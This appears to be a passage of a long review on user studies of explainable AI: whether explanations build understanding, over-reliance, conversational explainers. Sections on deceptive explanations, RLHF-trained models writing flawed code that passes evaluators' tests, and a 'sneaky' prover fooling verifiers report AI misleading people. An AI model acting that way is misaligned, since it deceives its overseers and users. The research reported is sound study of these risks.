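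LIME is the attribution method described earlier. Anchor finds a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, that makes the same prediction very likely. The prototype method uses a network that classifies an input by its similarity to stored examples and shows the closest one. The decision-boundary method lists a series of edits that would change the prediction. The fifth explanation combines the other four. The table shows the change in students' accuracy in percentage points, with the same answers grouped first by type of data and then by type of test.

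| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant, and even those may be due to chance, since about one in 20 comparisons would pass the usual threshold by luck if no explanation worked. The students had also had more practice by the second round, and no group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for some of the gains. But the study was small, with margins of error of around eight to thirteen points, so it may have missed smaller benefits from some explanations.

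In one of the failures, the network had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and students had to predict how it would classify a garbled version in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words had changed. The network classified the new version as negative. Anchor had attributed the first classification to the word "bittersweet". That rule may have been true of the original sentence, but it no longer applied once the word was gone, so it gave students no basis for a prediction. LIME gave very low weights to the changed words, which suggested that changing them wouldn't matter. With explanations of one kind or another, only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

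Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". On the income records, the combined explanation was rated 5.1, second only to LIME, but raised students' accuracy by just 0.3 percentage points. Hase and Bansal also checked whether students were right more often about cases whose explanations they rated higher. Raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy between a three-point drop and a five-point gain, so they found no evidence that ratings predict accuracy.

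In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran a much larger test with lay people. Across four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model multiplied each input by a fixed amount and added the results, so each extra bathroom, for example, added $350,000. Some participants saw the whole formula and others saw only the predicted price. The formula used either two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, or eight, which included the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The predictions for nearly all the test apartments were the same in every group, so any differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

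In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants studied ten apartments and then guessed what the model would predict for new ones. People who saw the two-input formula came closest. People who saw the eight-input formula did worst, behind even those who saw the eight inputs without a formula. The second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to American averages, gave the same result, although the comparison with the eight-input formula wasn't part of the original plan for either experiment.

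This is a harder case for faithfulness than the heatmaps, because no explanation can be more faithful than the model's own formula. Anyone who followed the eight-input version with a calculator would have predicted every price correctly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload. They also found that people who could see the formula were less likely to correct a mistaken price for an unusual apartment. In a later experiment, this difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out what was odd about the apartment.

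Their results also qualify Rudin's case for models that people can read. A model may be fully visible and still have more in it than an ordinary person will work through. The points table suggested earlier for the lender would have six inputs, making it closer in size to the formula people couldn't use than to the one they could. The lender would have to test the table on applicants before claiming that they could understand it.

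### When researchers call something else understanding

The counterfactual in the earlier credit example gave the applicant exact values to reach, whereas an interval counterfactual gives ranges. For example, the applicant might learn that the lender would approve any on-time rate from 90% to 95% combined with any credit use from 50% to 60%. This seems more useful because the applicant can see how much each value can vary.

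*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 236 people, who estimated house prices with the help of an AI. One group got no explanation, and the others got feature attributions, ordinary counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The summary reports the "superiority of interval explanations" in increasing understanding of the model, but the results support this less strongly than the wording suggests.

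The advantage appeared in the first round, where participants saw a house's details, the AI's predicted price and the explanation, then estimated the true price. People with interval explanations made smaller errors than people with none. By Chen and colleagues' distinction, this tests understanding of the task, not of the model. It may not test even that, because an explanation that only persuaded people to move towards the AI's figure would also have reduced their errors. People generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI.

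In the second round, which tested forward simulation, participants saw only the details of a house and had to say what the AI would predict. The four groups did not differ significantly. In the first round, the three kinds of explanation also did not differ significantly from one another. In the third round, people given interval explanations handed more decisions to the AI than people given no explanation. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that explanations may help people interpret a single prediction without enabling them to reproduce the AI's behaviour. An applicant would be right to want help interpreting a single prediction, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone learned how the model worked.

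### Why people think they have understood

Psychologists first demonstrated the illusion of explanatory depth with things like bicycles and crossbows, which people believe they understand until someone asks them to explain them. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in people without technical training who were learning about a model from SHAP attributions. They ran a moderated study with 40 participants and another study with 107 online workers.

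Participants played private lenders on an invented website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with the predicted risk that each borrower would miss a payment, and shading showed how much each detail had contributed to the prediction. The model was a random forest, which took a majority vote among 100 decision trees. Each tree is readable, but the forest's overall behaviour is hard to grasp. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers tested them on it.

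Chromik and colleagues give two reasons to expect this from attributions. People may turn a few cases into a general rule and not notice the exceptions until they have to state the rule. They may also mistake knowing which details the model uses for knowing how it combines them. A credit applicant who took the +4 for seven loans as a reason to take out an eighth would be making both mistakes.

Testing people before asking how well they understand may lower their confidence without making them good judges of what they know. Baer and colleagues asked for ratings only after people had made 40 predictions, 20 of them with feedback, and the ratings were still a poor guide to participants' understanding.

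Language models could make this problem more common, because they can add a fluent commentary to any chart. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel showed 128 people seven charts of the kind that explanation software produces for decisions such as assessing credit risk or finding faults in circuit boards. Each person saw every chart once by itself and once beside a commentary by GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that had received the image and some background on the task. After each viewing, they rated two statements from 1 to 5.

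With the commentary, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Reported understanding rose for all seven charts, and people who seldom used explanation tools gained the most. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the checks for attention and honesty, but the gains were slightly larger among those 75, so careless answers don't explain them. An earlier group of 63 people, who had commentaries by an older model, showed the same pattern.

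Truss and colleagues didn't test what participants had understood. Participants never had to predict an output, answer a question about a chart, spot an error or decide whether to accept the model's advice. Almost all of the rise in trust went along with the rise in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues accept that this could mean either that the text taught people something or that it gave them an illusion of understanding. They recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for later work, especially where the stakes are high.

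Readers probably did learn something. The commentary for the circuit board explained that yellow marked the areas that had most influenced the model and blue marked those with little influence, which a newcomer couldn't have known from the colours alone. But the same commentary ended by claiming that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That sentence alone could have given readers a reason to trust the prediction without teaching them anything about how the model worked. This heatmap also had the largest gain in perceived understanding.

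People spent only about 5% longer on a page with a commentary, a difference small enough to be chance. The commentary may have saved them time puzzling over the chart, or they may have skimmed the text. This is also an odd sample for drawing conclusions about newcomers, because 59% of participants said they used explanation tools at least weekly.

Low ratings can be informative. Siddhant Bhambri and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on several kinds of reasoning text, including DeepSeek-R1's raw chains of thought and tidier versions of them, and asked 100 people how interpretable each kind was. The models performed best after training on the raw chains of thought, which people rated as the least interpretable. The participants didn't have to predict anything from the text. But given the illusion of explanatory depth, people are probably more reliable when they report that they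 can't follow something than when they report that they can.

A developer could respond by showing people a cleaned-up summary of the reasoning. Readers would probably rate it more highly, but it might omit the real cause of the answer. In Young's tests of planted hints, models mentioned the hint far less often in their final answers than in their reasoning.

### Where the measures disagree

Making predictions, stating the rule and rating one's own understanding test different abilities, so a study that uses only one can miss a failure another would catch. None of them measures whether a person recognises which questions an explanation leaves unanswered, but some experiments with dialogue have measured this. The examples in the last column come from the experiments above.

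| Measure | What it can miss | Where it disagrees with another measure |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output | Whether the person knows the reason. People may learn a knack, or guess from what they already know about the subject | With perfect heatmaps, 11 of the 23 accurate predictors could not name the rule |
| Stating the rule | Knowledge that people can use but can't put into words. A vague answer may also earn credit by luck | With heatmaps that were 85% correct, 9 of the 17 people who named the rule predicted less than 80% of the labels |
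| Rating one's own understanding | Mistakes that the person doesn't know about, and the effect of a fluent or reassuring text | With heatmaps that were 55% correct, 37% of people said they understood an AI that the group could barely predict better than by guessing |

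## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions or merely persuade

Someone may do well on a comprehension test and still not use the explanation when making a decision. Asking people to predict an AI's output forces them to pay attention to the AI, but a loan officer with forty applications to get through can accept its recommendation without reading the reasons. Researchers who wanted to know whether explanations help in practice therefore studied decisions. In a typical experiment, participants see a question, an AI's answer and sometimes an explanation, then give their own answer, which the researchers mark as right or wrong. The participants are in the loan officer's position, not the refused applicant's, and most have been online workers with no special knowledge of the subject.

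Better decisions don't prove that anyone understood the explanation. Suppose a loan officer has to say whether each of 100 applicants will repay, and the AI is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, the officer accepts 60% of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and makes 56 correct decisions: 48 by accepting right answers and 8 by rejecting wrong ones. If a persuasive explanation raises acceptance to 80%, again regardless of whether the AI is right, the officer makes 64 + 4 = 68 correct decisions but is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In general, if an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability p, and acceptance of right and wrong answers alike rises by d, accuracy rises by (2p − 1)d, which is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

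Gagan Bansal (not the Bansal who worked with Hase), Wu and colleagues (2020) suspected in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that something like this explained many encouraging results. They listed eight earlier studies in which explanations had seemed to help, and in every one the AI did better alone than people did with its help. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time unaided and 75% of the time with the AI, which scored 87% by itself. Bansal and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, complementary performance, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either does alone, so people can't meet it by accepting all of the AI's answers.

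### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested the same explanations both ways. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time. For half the meals, its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, and for the other half it showed four plates it classed as similar. An attentive reader could often spot the AI's mistakes from either kind of explanation. On one plate, for instance, the AI had mistaken apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

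In the prediction test, 183 people learned the true answer and predicted what the AI would decide. In a separate experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's answer and an explanation.

| | Ingredient lists | Similar plates |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: share who preferred this kind | 38% | 62% |
| Deciding: share who preferred this kind | 63% | 37% |
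| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People making decisions caught more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates than when they saw ingredient lists, but the prediction test did not reveal this difference. Preferences also reversed between the two experiments, and people making decisions preferred the ingredient lists even though they caught fewer mistakes with them. Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains this. Participants in the prediction test found the ingredient lists more demanding, and people who only had to decide may have skipped the work and accepted the AI's answer.

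Explanations of either kind raised accuracy from 68% to 74%, but the AI alone scored 75%, so the gain could have come from persuading people to follow the AI. Only 19 people saw the AI's answer without an explanation, although Buçinca and colleagues say they repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

This comprehension test was unusually weak, because participants knew the true answer and saw an explanation of the same case they were predicting, so I would not conclude that comprehension tests in general fail to predict decisions. When the explanation was wrong, participants predicted the AI's answer only about 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most of them apparently assumed that the AI would get it right, even though the explanation listed the wrong ingredients. A test that required people to learn how the AI behaves and apply that knowledge to new cases might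 have predicted their decisions better.

### Explanations that raise acceptance

Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that participants would gain no advantage by copying the AI. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. The AI was right 84% of the time on reviews and 65% on the LSAT. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and a larger one for beating the AI's score on reviews.

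Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was highlighted words or phrases, and for the LSAT, it was a one- or two-sentence argument that the researchers wrote. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations produced no detectable further improvement. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, they scored 88%. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

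Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people did about 5% better if they saw an explanation of its answer than if they saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to be wary of the AI because most of its mistakes on these reviews were easy to see.

The researchers also tried explanations that argued for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but didn't get significantly more answers right. With expert-written explanations of this kind, 70% of participants in the beer task said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Like the ratings of understanding in earlier experiments, these opinions were a poor guide to performance. In a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had worked, 29 said the explanations helped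 them skim the text, and 17 said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning.

The loan officer example shows how acceptance of the AI's advice can rise while the accuracy of the officer's decisions stays the same. The AI is again right about 80 of 100 applicants, and the other numbers are invented.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Checkable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's answer when it is right (of 80) | 70 | 76 | 76 |
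| Accepts the AI's answer when it is wrong (of 20) | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Accepts the AI's answer overall (of 100) | 78 | 90 | 80 |
| Makes the correct decision (of 100) | 82 | 82 | 92 |

The persuasive explanation leads the officer to accept six more right answers and six more wrong ones, so the number of correct decisions stays at 82. Researchers who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanation had no effect, while those who measured only acceptance might call it a success. The harm is greater over-reliance, since the officer now accepts 70% of the AI's wrong answers instead of 40%. The checkable explanation lets the officer reject most of the wrong answers, and researchers have produced similar explanations for a few tasks.

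### Making answers cheaper to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) think people decide, perhaps without noticing, whether checking an AI is worth the effort. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people may do neither. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking the AI much easier than doing the task themselves.

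One experiment tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw a highlighted path to the exit it had chosen. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

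In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no detectable difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50. The small mazes were easy to solve without it. In later studies:

- Directions in words ("left, up, right") were no better than giving the answer alone, presumably because following them through a maze is tedious.
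- When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version.
- People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

These results are good evidence that over-reliance depends on effort and reward, so it isn't an inevitable effect of showing people an explanation. They provide less evidence about whether people understand the AI, since a person can see that a line crosses a wall without knowing how the AI looks for exits.

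Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, generalize this idea. They argue that explanations help a person and an AI together outperform either alone, which is called complementary performance, only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer. They list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the 24 results where it did not let them check showed complementary performance, and in those three, people did just as well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were published, and they acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree. A fairer test would classify the explanations before the experiment was run.

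Two of Fok and Weld's examples explain an answer by highlighting a passage. If the question is where Einstein was born, a reader can confirm the answer from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source that names Ulm. But highlighted praise for a film's special effects isn't enough to confirm that a review is positive, because the review may go on to call the film terrible. Whether people can check an answer also depends on what they know. Fok and Weld cite a theorem by Chen and colleagues, which implies that people need some intuition about a task to judge whether a model has made a mistake.

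Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets the person check the answer. This is a difficulty for anyone who puts faithfulness first, as Moore and Paris did. Suppose a program finds the exit to a maze by an obscure calculation, then draws a path that it didn't use in the calculation. The path still lets someone check the exit, while a list of a large model's weights would be faithful but wouldn't help anyone check its answer. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn what an AI can do over time, and that developers need them to find faults. It still follows from their argument that an explanation can improve someone's decisions without giving them a better mental model of the AI.

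Lending decisions are hard to verify from an explanation. A table of attributions can show a loan officer that a late payment counted most against an applicant, but the officer can't use it to check whether the applicant would repay, since that depends on events that haven't happened yet. At most, the table can expose a flaw, such as a late payment that the officer knows was the bank's mistake. Fok and Weld think explanations seldom reveal flaws this clearly, because an AI can have a plausible reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a correct one.

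Fok and Weld also object to the usual measure of over-reliance, which counts accepting a wrong answer from the AI as a failure. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. Always accepting the AI's answer is sensible, but the usual measure would still count the rare errors as over-reliance. They would instead ask whether the person accepts the AI's answer when the AI is more likely to be right than the person is. This seems fairer to people, although the usual measure is still useful for comparing two explanations of the same AI, as in the loan officer's table.

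Another of their examples shows that being able to verify an AI's answers helps little when the AI is rarely right. An AI sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people recognise every correct answer and reject every wrong one. After rejecting an answer, people still have to find the right one themselves. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would therefore reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and someone who is right 50% of the time alone would reach only 55%.

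### When the explanation is an argument

When language models explain an answer, they often give reasons to believe it instead of describing how they reached it. These reasons could help people check the answer, but they could also make a wrong answer sound right.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions along with a model's explanation of its answer to each, and asked them to estimate how likely the answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

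The researchers also recorded the probability that each model had assigned to its own answer, which the participants didn't see. They took pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and counted how often the right one had received the higher estimate. Guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities gave 75% to 78%, while the estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations gave about 59% to 60%. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful that their explanations did not convey.

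In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations of different lengths. People were more confident in an answer after a long explanation (typically 115 words for GPT-3.5) than after a short one, and least confident when the model said only how sure it was, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]." But longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when the model only stated how sure it was.

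Steyvers and colleagues then looked at cases where the wording happened to match the model's own probability, with "I am not sure" for low values and "I am sure" for high ones. People's estimates in those cases were noticeably closer to the truth, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look it up or ask an expert, and these participants could do neither.

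Longer explanations made people more confident in both right and wrong answers. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested explanations for deliberately wrong answers in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. They asked 1,192 people to rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then said whether each statement was true or false, and for about half the participants it also gave a reason. Participants could then revise their ratings. Around half of the AI's verdicts were deliberately wrong, with reasons generated by GPT-3.

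| Effect on average belief (1–5 scale) | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict without a reason | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change when the AI gave a reason | +0.32 | −0.72 |

Most of the damage came from the AI's verdict, but the reason made it worse. People who did well on a test of resisting their first impulse were not detectably better protected, and people who said they knew about the subject were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive reason for it. Participants were less convinced by a false headline when the reason didn't logically support the verdict. In one of the study's examples, the AI backed a headline about the news channel Newsmax planning to expand by saying that the channel had supported Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager. Both claims could be true even if Newsmax had no plans to expand.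 A reader can notice that kind of gap without knowing the facts, so checking the logic offers some protection, but not against a valid argument from a false premise.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This is weaker evidence than their title suggests. They hadn't planned the comparison, and honest explanations may have had less room to change ratings because some people already leaned towards the truth. They had also selected the explanations for quality. The trivia materials also seem to contain a mistake. The paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the explanation that it is painted orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This doesn't affect the results in the table, which come only from the headlines.

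The models in these two studies are now old. Current models write more fluently, which might make their wrong answers more convincing, but they are also right more often, so people are more often right to accept their answers. Neither study can show which effect is larger.

### Training for approval and training for checkability

GPT-3 wrote the deceptive reasons because the researchers asked for them, but a model might also learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of tuning chat models on people's judgements, carries this risk because a model can get more reward either by being right more often or by making its mistakes harder to see.

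*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied whether models learn to persuade people of wrong answers under ordinary training, without rewards designed to cause it. The researchers compared people's judgments of a model's answers with the known correct answers, before and after RLHF. On a programming task, the trained models learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the human evaluators had devised. The programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. This behavior resembles the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues imagined, which gives whatever answer would satisfy a person. However, a program that passes weak tests doesn't show that the model had represented the truth and withheld it.

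An obvious response is to reward a model for answers that survive a serious attempt to find fault with them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models against each other to do this:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
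3. A "sneaky" prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

The sneaky prover keeps finding mistakes that the verifier misses, and the verifier learns to catch them. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that a stricter verifier will accept. Using a small verifier also discourages the helpful prover from relying on steps that only a powerful model could follow.

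As training went on, people working under time pressure also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. This is encouraging, because joint training in the guessing game had produced some messages that people couldn't follow. But people became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The method therefore also produces a model that is better at fooling people, and its benefits depend on the developer deploying the helpful prover.

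The main difference between the two kinds of training is that training for approval rewards convincing mistakes, while the prover-verifier game uses them to improve the verifier. Neither rewards a model for describing its own reasoning accurately, so a solution that people can check could still be unlike the computation that produced the answer.

The game also needs problems whose solutions the trainers can mark as correct or incorrect. A lender would struggle to provide them, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

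## Experiments with explanation through dialogue

In most of the experiments so far, the explanation stayed the same however the participant interpreted it. Someone who misread a heatmap couldn't ask about it, a limitation Moore and Swartout criticized in expert systems in 1989. Experimenters have also tested several conversational explainers, which let participants ask questions. In one case, a person rather than a machine typed the answers.

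### From a question to a computed answer

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, describe an explainer for models that work on tables of data, such as medical or credit records. Suppose a nurse asks how lowering glucose by ten would change the likelihood of diabetes among men over twenty. TalkToModel would answer like this:

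1. A language model translates the question into a short program: select the men over twenty, subtract ten from their glucose, compute the likelihood of diabetes.
2. Ordinary software runs the program on the data and the diabetes model.
3. The software puts the result into a prewritten sentence, which also states the group and the change it used.

If the nurse then asks "what if you increased it instead?", the program can look back and reuse the group from the previous question.

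The language model never writes the answer, so it can't make up a number, but it can misread the question. Slack and colleagues had online workers rephrase 50 questions for each of three datasets and checked whether the translation exactly matched the correct program. Their best language model translated 64% to 77% of questions correctly, depending on the dataset, but only 24% to 51% when the correct program had a structure missing from the training examples. When a question is mistranslated, the nurse gets a correct answer to a question she didn't ask. If the answer states the group and the change, she can notice the error by reading that part.

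Questions about why the model made a prediction need a feature attribution, and attribution methods often disagree. TalkToModel runs SHAP and four versions of LIME, then uses whichever does best on a test of faithfulness:

Fudge(f, x, m) = (1/N) · Σ |f(x) − f(x + εₙ ⊙ m)|

Here f(x) is the model's output for a person with inputs x, and εₙ is the nth of N sets of small random changes. The mask m keeps the changes to the inputs that the attribution ranks highest and cancels the rest. The software does the calculation for the top input, then the top two, and so on up to half of the inputs, and adds up the results. Changing the inputs that matter most should change the output most, so a higher total suggests a better ranking. The software gives the person whichever of five attributions has the highest total, though that attribution could still be poor.

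Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel on 45 healthcare workers, 43 of whom knew nothing about machine learning beyond what they had read online. Each answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, five with TalkToModel and five with a popular dashboard of charts and menus. Thirteen people with graduate-level training in machine learning did the same.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
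|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions they could answer | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: accuracy on those questions | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Trained in machine learning: questions they could answer | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Trained in machine learning: accuracy on those questions | 62.5% | 100% |

Multiplying the rows together shows that the healthcare workers answered about 79% of all the questions correctly by conversation and 49% with the dashboard. They were also about twice as fast by conversation. Training in machine learning didn't help with the dashboard, which suggests that the difficulty was in finding the information. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important inputs for one patient, which took several steps through the menus to answer.

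The participants used TalkToModel while they answered, and the questions were about facts it could look up, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for patient 49. So non-experts can get facts about a model by asking for them, which is useful in a hospital. Nobody tested whether these healthcare workers could predict anything about the model once they stopped using TalkToModel.

### Follow-up questions

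In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) tested what conversation could achieve without first building a good chatbot. Half of their 120 participants chatted with what they thought was a machine, but a human expert typed the replies (a "Wizard-of-Oz" experiment). The other half had only written material. All were adults with no background in explanation research, and nearly half came from the humanities and social sciences.

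The explanations were pictures showing which parts of a photograph an image classifier had relied on. Half the participants saw pictures made with LIME, and half saw heatmaps made with Grad-CAM. In the test, three networks had given a photograph the same label, with only the highlighting differing, and participants had to choose the network that would be most accurate on new photographs. A network that had relied on a cat's head and body, for example, was a better choice than one that had relied partly on the background. After five of these choices, the conversation group discussed a different example with the hidden expert, while the reading group reread the explanation for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation. Everyone then took the same test again.

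| Explanation and group | Correct choices, before and after | Self-rated understanding (1–7), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% → 53% | 4.0 → 5.3 |
| LIME, reading | 37% → 40% | 4.6 → 4.6 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% → 92% | 4.2 → 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% → 79% | 4.1 → 4.4 |

Talking to an expert helped people understand the explanations, but rereading them did not. People also did better on pictures they hadn't discussed, so the expert wasn't just supplying answers. But after the conversation, people with LIME rated their understanding almost as highly as people with Grad-CAM, although they were right about half the time and the Grad-CAM group was right nine times in ten. Trust rose by about the same amount in both groups. A good conversation seems to make people feel that they understand, even when they don't understand much.

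Zhang and colleagues also chose photographs on which the better networks had more sensible highlighting. That was reasonable for testing whether people could read the pictures, but the experiment did not test explanations that mislead. The explainer was a machine learning expert who could improvise freely, so the result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

Most of the 397 questions that participants asked were about basic ideas, such as what a deep learning model is, what an explanation method is for and how it produces its picture. Swartout's medical students had also asked what words meant. An explainer that answers only questions about the model's decisions will probably disappoint many newcomers.

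*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) used software as the explainer and also examined reliance. People who could converse with the explainer understood the AI better and trusted it more than people who had a dashboard. Both groups over-relied on the AI, though, and using a language model to run the conversation made this worse. He et al. suspect that the illusion of explanatory depth caused the over-reliance. This fits the earlier experiments on decisions, in which fuller explanations often made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

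### Answers that were not in the explanation

Someone who feels they have understood may not ask a follow-up question. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people to find out whether they would notice when an explanation didn't contain what they wanted to know. All nine had applied for a credit card, and none had formal training in machine learning.

Participants saw the three kinds of explanation from the credit example, one at a time. For each, they had to say which three inputs had affected the score most, whether a particular value had helped or hurt, which way the score would move if that value rose, and what would bring the score up to 50. None of the three explanations contains enough information to answer all four questions.

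People read the charts well. All nine got the ranking right from the attributions, for instance. When the answer wasn't there, however, they rarely said so. They made up a rule about how the chart worked and read an answer off it:

- With attributions, four people took the sign of a contribution as a guide to which way to change the value. This is the mistake of the applicant who sees +4 for seven loans and takes out an eighth.
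- With the counterfactual, seven assumed that the inputs it changed were the ones that had mattered most. In the credit example that would leave out the late payment.
- With ICE curves, all nine judged importance from the shape of the curves, usually reasoning that a steep one must matter more. All nine also assumed that one applicant's curves would hold for everybody else.

Xuan and colleagues call these "leaky explanations", after a software term for a simplification that works until the user needs a detail it hides. A reader can see from an ICE curve how the score responds to one input without knowing how the software drew the curve, but they need to know how it was drawn to understand why it can't rank the inputs.

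Next, participants saw all three explanations side by side, which gave them the answers that had been missing. Many still relied on the chart they liked best. One participant had already inferred the ranking from the ICE curves. When the attributions appeared to match it, the participant took this as confirmation that the curves showed importance. Another couldn't make sense of the attributions and ignored them.

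A chatbot did little better. Much like TalkToModel, it used a language model to choose an explanation method and software to do the calculation. It answered people's questions but didn't tell them what was wrong with the inference they had already made. One participant read the attributions and still believed that the inputs in the counterfactual were the important ones. Another still wanted to rank inputs from the ICE curves, because the curves showed the effect of changes as well as the current position.

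Teachers know this problem. A student who has a wrong idea can learn the right one and keep both. Xuan and colleagues borrowed a remedy from research on refutation texts, which name a misconception, say why it is wrong and then supply the correct account. Their Explanation Navigator keeps notes on what each kind of chart is for, how the software makes it and what nobody can conclude from it. If the applicant looks at the table of attributions and asks whether an eighth loan would help, the Navigator:

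1. works out that the question is about the effect of a change;
2. checks its notes and finds that attributions can't answer this;
3. tells the applicant that the +4 compares seven loans with an average applicant's number, so it can't show what an eighth would do;
4. brings up the ICE curve for number of loans, which falls after seven, and explains why this chart can answer the question.

GPT-5.1 interprets the questions and words the replies, while separate software computes the charts. GPT-5.1 chose the right tool for 83 of 100 questions sampled from the trial.

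### The trial with 316 people

Xuan and colleagues then ran an online trial, mostly with people who reported little knowledge of AI. Each person got either attributions or ICE curves and practised on two applicants. A third had only the chart and a short note about it. Another third had a restricted Navigator that stopped at step 3, after explaining what the chart couldn't show. The rest had the full version. People in the chat groups had to ask at least five questions about each applicant.

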